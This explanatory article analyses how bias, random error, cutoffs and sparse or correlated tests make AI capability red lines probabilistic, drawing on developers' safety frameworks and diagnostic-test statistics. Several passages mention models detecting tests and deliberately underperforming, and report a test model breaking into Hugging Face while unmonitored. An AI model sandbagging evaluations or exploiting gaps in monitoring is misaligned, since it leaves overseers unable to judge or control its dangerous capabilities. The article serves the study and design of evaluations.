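# How evaluation error makes AI capability red lines probabilistic

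## Capability red lines and how they are tested

A capability red line is a rule that forbids developing or releasing an AI model once it can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of the model's benefits. The usual candidates are helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without human guidance, and automating AI research. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published policies built around capabilities like these, and a campaign with wide scientific support is calling on governments to agree on common limits.

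Developers learn what a model can do by giving it tasks and examining the results, because they cannot observe its capabilities directly. To apply a red line, they therefore need an evaluation, meaning a test or study of what the model can do. An error in the evaluation can lead them to clear a model that is over the line or stop one that is not.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, traces the idea of an absolute limit to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited, not just managed. The comparison with these treaties explains why a red line has moral force better than it explains how to enforce one. An inspector who finds a store of landmines has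 found what the treaty bans. Chemical and biological materials are harder to police because many have civilian uses. An AI capability is harder still, because it belongs to a general-purpose system that also writes software and explains homework, and it may appear only when someone prompts the system in the right way.

### One threshold, four terms

Red lines, capability thresholds, risk thresholds and cutoffs are easily confused, but one row of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how they differ. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and the policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

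The row begins with a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires new safeguards or a halt. This threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

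A *risk threshold* limits the harm itself, or its probability. In the same row Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is a risk standard without a number, and some researchers want developers to state one. A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. For example, a model with a dangerous capability poses little risk while it is kept on an isolated computer. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets are defended.

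The *cutoff* is the evaluation result that triggers the rule. A hypothetical cutoff might be 80% on a virology exam, or novices completing twice as many laboratory steps with the model as without it. Anthropic's policy contains no such figure for this threshold. The company writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive. In October 2024 it stopped fixing tests in advance, saying they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative relative to the actual threshold", a description that fits both kinds of error. A cutoff still exists in practice, because some body of evidence would tip the decision, but nobody has written down what it is.

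The row is not a *red line* in the strict sense. A model past the threshold calls for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also undertakes to explain, in periodic Risk Reports, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a true red line leaves no room for that weighing. The measurement problem is the same either way, because someone has to decide whether the model is past the threshold before any consequence can follow.

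### What the current thresholds cover

Google and OpenAI draw comparable lines. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High level for biology and chemistry.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help amounts to | Compared with what |
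|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated for this threshold |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create known threats | The tools available in 2021 |

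Each red line depends on how an adjective or adverb is interpreted. Jackson and colleagues observe that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the number needed for consistent enforcement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it is unclear whether the High threshold refers to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

This vagueness differs from measurement error. Even if a perfect test showed that a model enables one novice in a thousand, the developer would still not know whether the model had crossed the red line. Better drafting can remove some of that doubt, but it can't reduce the error in the test. For a second threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic's footnotes specify harm at least comparable to COVID-19, a team with millions of dollars, scarce specialists who number in the hundreds, and a baseline of the best AI models of 2023.

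### From the words to a decision

The first step is a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what stops them today. Google defines its critical levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for them. This can introduce error because people don't write tests for paths they haven't foreseen.

Evaluators then choose tasks to stand in for the dangerous steps. They cannot ask volunteers to release a pathogen, so they use written questions, harmless laboratory work or written plans. Any substitute may be easier or harder than the step it replaces, or may depend on a different skill.

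The test then produces a score or an expert's judgement. This result depends on chance and on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capability through good prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The model may also detect the test and deliberately underperform. When people grade the answers, they may disagree.

Someone must then compare the result with a cutoff. Google's framework is the clearest current case of a cutoff that differs from the capability threshold. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If Google looks more closely after an alert and concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it lets the company move the cutoff after seeing the result.

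People make the final decision. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. So a sound test can still lead to a wrong decision if the people deciding misread the evidence or give in to commercial pressure.

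OpenAI went through the later steps publicly in the summer of 2026. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had therefore acted more than three weeks before it confirmed the capability.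 A company that waited for a positive finding would have treated the same model as below the threshold during those weeks.

OpenAI also made the opposite mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. No monitoring was running because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The underestimate led to a misjudgement about monitoring, which Constantin does not describe as a missed threshold.

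### The main kinds of evaluation

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers hundreds or thousands of questions, on laboratory troubleshooting for instance, and a program or a grader marks the answers. Developers can repeat the test on every version of a model. But knowing the answer is only part of doing the work, and a question set can't distinguish between models once they score near the top. Jackson and colleagues report wide agreement that such benchmarks help show whether a capability exists but are of little help in judging how likely or how consequential its use would be.

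In agent tasks, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs "cyber ranges", which are practice networks for the model to attack. These tests come closer to real conditions, but the results depend on the tools and time the testers allow.

In expert red-teaming, specialists look for dangerous behaviour using whatever methods they choose. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led testing in which Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits. Such a success is strong evidence that the capability is present, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a different expert or another week of testing might have found something.

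In an uplift trial, researchers recruit participants who lack expertise, give one group the model and the other only public tools, and have specialists score what each group produces. This design fits the wording of the chemical and biological thresholds best, since most of them concern the difference a model makes. It is also slow and expensive, and Jackson and colleagues warn that data on what people achieve without AI will grow scarce as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. If the baseline is 2021 tools, or a world without generative AI, the comparison group must give up tools that many people now use every day.

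### Who uses such lines, and who wants them

Developers are the main users of capability red lines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These policies change often. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fits the systems it builds. But its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability.

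Similar requirements are beginning to appear in law. The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act and applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, commits its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It does not define those methods, as Jackson and colleagues point out, though it does require a safety margin. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions in the sample addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

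The most prominent request for international limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations supported it; Pachocki is a signatory. The organisers describe red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", and leave the choice of specific lines to scientists and diplomats.

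Their examples show that only some red lines need capability tests. A ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system does not, because whether it has been broken depends on what a government has done. But enforcing a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" requires testing whether an agent has that capability. A separate document, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of dialogues among AI scientists, would make developers responsible for demonstrating that their systems will not cross the lines.

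The Global Call's deadline is now close. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a French initiative, and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French Center for AI Safety, whose director is a lead organiser of the Global Call, objected that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to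 evaluate its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Suppose governments did agree on a red line and worded it without any vagueness. Write *C* for a model's true capability and *T* for the threshold. The written rule forbids the model whenever *C* ≥ *T*, but nobody observes *C*. Evaluators observe a result *X*, which may be a single score or a file of evidence, and compare it with a cutoff *c*, so the rule they can apply takes effect when *X* ≥ *c*. *X* depends on *C*, but also on the tasks, the elicitation effort, and luck. Is a line that is categorical on paper still categorical when evaluators apply it using a fallible test?

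## False alarms and misses at a capability threshold

A red line defined in absolute terms becomes probabilistic when evaluators apply it with a fallible test. A model's probability of being stopped rises with its true capability. The test's bias, its random error and the cutoff determine where that probability rises and how steeply.

### From a step to a curve

Suppose capability lies on a scale from 0 to 100 and the threshold *T* is 60. Let θ be the model's true capability, the *C* of the inequality above. The evaluation yields a score

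*X* = θ − *b* + *e*

Here *b* is the downward bias, the average amount by which the score understates the model's capability, for instance because the testers didn't draw out its full ability or the model deliberately underperformed. The term *e* is random error from sources such as the choice of tasks, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If *e* is normally distributed, about two-thirds of scores fall within σ of their average.

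The rule triggers when *X* ≥ *c*, which happens whenever *e* ≥ *c* + *b* − θ. The probability of that is

P(trigger) = Φ((θ − *b* − *c*) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its centre.

With the cutoff at 60, a perfect test, one with no bias or random error, never triggers for a model below 60 and always triggers for a model at 60 or above. Plotted against θ, its probability of triggering is a step, which is the red line as written. Any random error turns that step into an S-shaped curve. The table keeps the cutoff at 60, sets σ to 5, and compares an unbiased test with one that underestimates θ by 8 points on average.

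| True capability θ | P(trigger), no bias | P(trigger), *b* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 55 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 50% | 5% |
| 65 | 84% | 27% |
| 70 | 98% | 66% |
| 75 | 99.9% | 92% |

The unbiased test misses a model at 65 about 16% of the time and raises a false alarm over a model at 55 just as often. A model exactly at 60 has a 50% chance of being flagged. The bias shifts the curve 8 points to the right, so a model now has to be at 68 to have that 50% chance, and the test misses the model at 65 about 73% of the time. Because the biased test almost never raises a false alarm, a developer who judged it by false alarms alone would think it excellent.

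Quality engineers call this an operating characteristic curve. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a factory inspector checks a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The curve plots the probability of acceptance against the batch's true share of defective items. For a capability red line, it plots the probability of a trigger against the model's capability.

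Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, derived the same formula for a common manufacturing rule. A customer approves a production process if an index of how comfortably its output fits the specification reaches a fixed mark, often 1.33, and the supplier estimates the index from perhaps 20 to 50 parts. The mathematics is the same for an AI model, although there a high score is the worrying result. They proved that a process exactly on the mark has a chance of approval that tends to one half as the sample grows, so more measurement cannot settle that case. It does narrow the band of doubtful cases around the mark, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the band requires measuring four times as many parts.

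Jiang and Yang also point out that contracts and standards fix the 1.33 without regard to sample size, so nobody has chosen the resulting error rates. An AI developer who specifies only a cutoff of 60 hasn't chosen them either. The same policy misses 16% of models at 65 when σ is 5 and 31% when σ is 10.

The doubtful band matters more if models often land in it. Jiang and Yang found that processes near the threshold were common in a dataset of 880 manufactured dimensions. AI models may well be common there too, because capability tends to rise from one release to the next, and a developer who releases often will eventually have a model close to the threshold. Only a large jump in capability would take a series of models past the band without one landing in it.

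### Why a miss rate needs a capability attached

An evaluation's miss rate depends on how capable the dangerous models are. The unbiased test in the example misses 42% of models at 61, 16% at 65 and 2% at 70. With the same cutoff, an evaluator who validated the test on models at 70 would correctly report that it catches 98% of dangerous models, while one who used models at 61 would correctly report 58%.

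Averaging over all dangerous models doesn't solve this, because the average depends on how many models sit at each level, which a developer about to test a new model doesn't know. Factories instead choose two points on the curve in advance and set an error rate for each. One is a quality good enough that the inspector should nearly always accept the batch, and the other is bad enough that the inspector should nearly always reject it. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* warns that people who ignore the distance between such points end up with a "flawed perception of risk". An AI policy could do the same by stating, for example, that its evaluation should miss a model 5 points over the threshold no more than 5% of the time.

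The importance of errors near the line depends on what changes at 60. If danger grows smoothly with capability, a model at 61 is hardly more dangerous than one at 59, so frequent misses at 61 do little extra harm. Errors further from the line are more serious but rarer. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect test, but it is awkward for a defender of red lines because it treats 60 as one point in a gradual increase in danger, while the rule forbids everything from 60 upwards.

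### Moving the cutoff and improving the test

A developer who finds a 16% miss rate too high can lower the cutoff. With *c* at 55 the unbiased test misses only 2% of models at 65, but it now raises a false alarm over half of all models at 55. How far below the threshold to set a cutoff is a question of safety margins. The exchange itself follows from the formula. Take a dangerous model at θ₁ with miss rate *m*, and a harmless one at θ₀ with false alarm rate *f*. Then

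*m* = Φ((*c* + *b* − θ₁) / σ)  and  *f* = Φ((θ₀ − *b* − *c*) / σ)

Write z(*m*) and z(*f*) for the two quantities inside the brackets, and add them. The cutoff and the bias cancel:

z(*m*) + z(*f*) = −(θ₁ − θ₀) / σ

Suppose a model with a true score of 65 should trigger the red line, a model with a true score of 55 should not, and evaluation error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a cutoff of 60, the developer would miss the first model about 16% of the time and raise a false alarm on the second equally often. Lowering the cutoff to 55 would reduce misses to about 2% but increase false alarms to 50%. No cutoff can bring both rates down to 2%, because it would have to be 10 points from each true score, and the two scores are only 10 points apart. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 points would make 2% for both possible, with the cutoff at 60.

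A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of error rates that a test can reach as its cutoff moves. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) use such curves to study radiologists reading mammograms in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. They note that radiologists' cutoffs vary from person to person, and also depend on how common the disease is and what the reader thinks is at stake, financially or for the patient. Two equally skilled radiologists can therefore have quite different error rates, at different points on the same curve. Two AI companies with equally good tests could also have different error rates if they chose different cutoffs.

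People also disagree about which point to choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes this about thresholds that decide which companies and systems are audited: stakeholders differ on whether they would rather tolerate needless audits or dangerous systems that escape proper scrutiny. A false alarm about a capability can be a much greater burden than an audit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days after precautions over Astra began, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI had also extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, and it estimates the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. It would have faced the same delays and overhead with a harmless model until further tests cleared it.

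The bias cancels out of the last equation, so testers can correct for a bias that is constant and known. If they knew that *b* was 8, they could set the cutoff at 52 and recover the unbiased curve exactly. But they don't know *b*, and it may be larger for the models that matter most. Suppose *b* is 8 for the model at 65, which conceals some of its ability, and zero for the model at 55. Their average scores are then 57 and 55, which barely distinguish them. To miss the model at 65 only 16% of the time, testers would need a cutoff of 52, and the model at 55 would then set off a false alarm 73% of the time.

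Running the evaluation several times and averaging the scores reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. If the errors are independent, averaging four runs halves σ. For the unbiased test, this cuts both error rates from 16% to 2%. With a bias of 8, it raises the miss rate at 65 from 73% to 88%, because the averages cluster more tightly around 57, which is below the cutoff. A single noisy run sometimes scores above the cutoff by chance, and averaging makes this less likely. A narrow error bar on a capability score is therefore no evidence that the test is unlikely to miss.

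### Tests that thin out above the threshold

The score model assumes that a test works equally well all along the scale, but in practice evaluators build more tests for the dangers they already see than for worse ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this unevenness. It ranks dangers by severity on a single scale, *y*. The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which tests around severity *y* detect capabilities that dangerous. The evaluators' estimate of an AI system's danger is the highest severity at which any test detects a capability.

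Evaluators miss a crossing if every test between the threshold and the model's true level fails to reveal anything. To find the chance of that, cut the stretch between the two into thin slices of width d*y*. A slice reveals the capability with probability *r*(*y*)d*y* and stays silent with probability 1 − *r*(*y*)d*y*. Multiply the silent probabilities together, let the slices shrink, and the product becomes

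P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from the threshold to the true capability.

The integral is the total amount of testing between the threshold and the model. If it is 0, a miss is certain. The chance of a miss falls to 37% when the integral is 1 and to 5% when it is 3.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When the weaker set covers the whole scale evenly, the chance that it has still missed the crossing when the model reaches 10 is just under 0.1. (A sensitivity of 0.5 per unit reproduces this, since five units give exp(−2.5), or 0.08.) They then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The weaker set's chance of a miss rises to 0.4. The stronger set's chance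 rises from practically zero to only around 0.1, because nearly all of its detections happen between 5 and 6, before the sensitivity drops.

Strong tests below the threshold don't reduce the chance of a miss. When the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, that chance exceeds 80% for both sets. With the threshold at 8, for example, only two thinly tested units remain above it, and the chance of a miss is exp(−0.2), or 82%. The fourfold difference in quality no longer has any effect, because the integral covers only the range above the threshold and all the good testing lies below it. Of these results, this one bears most directly on red lines, because people tend to draw them at capabilities that no model yet has and for which few tests exist.

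In the score model, a dangerous AI model always becomes easier to catch as its capability grows, but in Bova and colleagues' model this happens only if there are tests at the higher levels. Where *r* is zero, an AI model can move far past the threshold without becoming more likely to trigger the rule. Sparse testing also biases the estimate downward. With a uniform sensitivity of *k* per unit, the estimate settles about 1/*k* below the true value on average, which is two units for the weaker set and half a unit for the stronger.

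Bova and colleagues track delay as well as outright misses. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the weaker set detects the crossing 1.5 steps late on average when testing is even. When testing thins out, the average delay falls to 1.27 steps, even though the tests have got worse. This is because the average leaves out crossings that are never detected, which now make up four in ten. Judging an evaluation programme by how promptly it caught past crossings can therefore make a worse programme look better.

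Putting all the effort into severe dangers can also delay detection. When Bova and colleagues swapped the sensitivities, so that testing was weak below level 6 and strong above it, the evaluators had little chance of noticing that the model had crossed the threshold at level 5 until it reached level 6, and they had seen no upward trend beforehand. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

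All of this rests on a strong assumption by Bova and colleagues that a model automatically fails any test aimed above its true level. This rules out false positives, so the estimate can never be too high. They made the assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge that real test suites can produce false positives. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a question set may look more capable than it is. The formula therefore describes only the part of the operating characteristic curve above the threshold. Because it leaves out false alarms, it shows only the benefit of adding tests, which makes it a poor guide to how many tests a developer should let trigger the rule.

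### Several tests feeding one decision

Developers seldom rely on a single test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the practice of setting a pass condition on a whole set of evaluations, some distance short of the capability threshold. The condition has to cover cases where the evaluations disagree.

One possibility is that any positive result triggers the rule, as in the model of Bova and colleagues. Another is that all the tests must agree. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, work out the consequences for any number of medical tests, on the assumption that the tests err independently. Under the "any" rule a miss requires every test to miss, so the miss rates multiply, but each added test is another chance of a false alarm. For *n* tests with miss rates *mᵢ*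 and false alarm rates *fᵢ*:

miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*
false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *fₙ*)

Under the "all" rule, the two formulas swap, so the false alarm rates multiply and each added test creates another chance of a miss. Here is how the false alarm and miss rates change for the unbiased test from the earlier example when evaluators combine independent tests of the same quality.

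| Rule | Misses at 65 | False alarms at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 16% | 16% |
| Any of two | 2.5% | 29% |
| Both of two | 29% | 2.5% |
| Any of three | 0.4% | 40% |
| All of three | 40% | 0.4% |
| At least two of three | 7% | 7% |

The "any" and "all" rules mostly trade one type of error for the other, much as changing the cutoff would. The majority rule reduces both error rates because three independent tests give more information than one. Averaging the three scores before comparing them with the cutoff would reduce each error rate further, to about 4%, because a pass or fail verdict discards how close the score was to the cutoff. But a virology exam, a cyber range and a red-teamer's report don't share a scale, so evaluators usually have to combine verdicts.

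A sequence of tests can amount to an "all" rule even if no one calls it that. Böttcher and colleagues show that giving a second test only to those who test positive on the first produces the same error rates as giving everyone both tests and requiring both to be positive, but uses fewer tests. An AI developer adopts this rule by running a cheap question set first and paying for an uplift trial only if the score looks worrying. Even a perfect trial can't catch a model that the question set has already cleared. Google's alert thresholds have this structure when a closer look can overturn the alert. OpenAI's process may have it too. The company uses cheap automated evaluations to keep up with frequent releases, checks them periodically with deeper studies, and has an internal Safety Advisory Group whose recommendations company leaders can reject. Each stage that can dismiss an alarm lowers the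 false alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

The default action when a result is uncertain matters as much as the number of stages. OpenAI's new monitoring system watches for bad behaviour during training and testing, and doesn't measure capability. It passes suspicious events through several automated checks. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A capability evaluation could work the same way, so that a model flagged by an early test is treated as having crossed the threshold unless later tests show that it hasn't.

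### Correlated errors

The figures in the table hold only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If whatever fools one test tends to fool the next, the chance that both miss is larger than the product of their miss rates. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, uses the standard correction, which adds the covariance of the two errors:

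P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance

Two tests behave more like a single test when their errors are correlated. If each test misses 16% of models at 65, the share missed by both is 2.5% when the misses are independent and 9% when their correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it is 16%, so the second test adds nothing. Correlation also reduces false alarms under the "any" rule, because the two tests tend to flag the same harmless models. A correlation of 0.5 between false alarms lowers the rate from 29% to 23%.

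*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from cancer diagnosis. Among adults with symptoms, a stool test for bowel cancer detected nine of the ten who had the disease. If a repeat test had been independent of the first, counting either positive result would have raised the detection rate from 90% to 99%. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate would have reached 94.5%. In the data it stayed at 90% because the repeat missed the same patient, and the repeat also produced 48 more false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cases are too few to establish how much a repeat helps in general, but the result is what one would expect when a test consistently misses certain cases.

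Correlation between tests can sometimes help. Mastrianni and colleagues treat correlation among diseased patients separately from correlation among healthy ones, and show that the two have opposite effects. When a positive result on either of two tests counts as a positive overall, performance improves if the tests tend to miss different sick patients but raise false alarms for the same healthy ones. For a capability red line, this is a reason to pick tests with different weaknesses, such as a written exam and a hands-on trial, before adding a second written exam.

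Repeating an evaluation on the same AI model gives a new random error *e* but leaves the bias *b* unchanged. Different evaluations can also share a bias, for example if the same team writes all the prompts or allows too little computing time in every evaluation. The worst case is a model that can tell when it is being tested and underperforms every time. A question set, an agent task and a week of expert red-teaming might then all miss the capability for the same reason, and an evaluator who multiplied their miss rates together would greatly underestimate the chance of all three missing it.

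## Chance variation in evaluation results

The worked example assumed a random error of 5 points, and the choice of questions alone can produce an error of that size. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of *n* unrelated questions correctly. The standard error is the typical distance between that share and the one the model would reach on an endless supply of similar questions:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

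With 60 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. It extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured score, here from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes 400 questions, and in the worked example, halving it cut the miss rate at 65 from 16% to 2%. A developer can probably add 300 exam questions, but not 300 more runs of a network attack that takes days.

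The formula fails at a score of zero, the result developers most want on a dangerous task. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that the model's true success rate is certain to be zero. A better method is to find the highest true success rate, *p*, at which 20 straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives about 14%. To rule out a success rate of even 1% at the same 95% confidence, testers would need 299 straight failures.

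### Related questions and repeated runs

Both calculations assume that the observations are independent. Exam questions often come in groups, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the social sciences' standard correction for this to AI testing, at a time when most question-and-answer results had no error bars. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points and the corrected one gave 1.34. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in many languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. A biology exam with ten questions on each of ten laboratory methods could have the same problem.

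Chance also enters when a model answers the same question twice, because language models normally pick their words partly at random. Miller separates this from the luck of which questions are on the exam. If testers ask each of *n* questions *K* times and average the answers, the variance of the final score (the square of its standard error) is

(*V*ₑ + *V*ᵣ / *K*) / *n*

Here *V*ₑ is the variation in difficulty between questions, and *V*ᵣ is the average variation between repeated answers to one question. Repeating the questions reduces only the error from *V*ᵣ. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so *V*ₑ is 1/12 and *V*ᵣ is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points if the model answers each question once and 3.5 points if it answers each four times. More repeats cannot bring it below 2.9 points. Running the test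 four times would halve the error only if each run used new questions.

Testers could instead remove the randomness by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Repeated answers would then all agree, but the test would measure a differently configured model. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless testers want to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, doing so triples the variance that would remain however many times the model answered each question. In another, it raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

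Results on a single agent task can vary from run to run. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs. The models' overall scores were still nearly identical between runs, with a correlation of at least 0.98, because averaging over many tasks cancels most of the noise. This makes rankings based on overall scores more reliable, but a red line may depend on a few demanding tasks, such as one complete attack on a practice network, which leaves few results to average.

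Some noise cancels when developers compare two models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading developers, includes a method in which a new model counts as safe enough if it performs no better than one already judged safe. Both models can answer the same questions, and a question that is unusually hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference question by question. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference without any extra testing. Comparison with a model already judged safe can't establish the safety of a new model that outperforms all such models.

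### Time horizons near the top of the scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known capability estimates with confidence intervals. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours on a two-hour task, because the horizon is measured in human time.

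The intervals have widened as the models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for these are more often guesses, and that the model had nearly exhausted the suite. Testers need tasks that a model mostly fails in order to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence to set an upper bound on the estimate. It also quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

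This interval runs from a little under half the estimate to five and a half times the estimate. If a policy drew its line at tasks that take a person 40 hours, Opus 4.6's central estimate would be well below it, but the interval would not exclude a crossing. The wide upper range reflects how METR's tests thin out above that line. Tests also thin out above the threshold in the model of Bova and colleagues, which leads to missed crossings.

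In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Its update of 20 November added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress. The longer tasks have not solved the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

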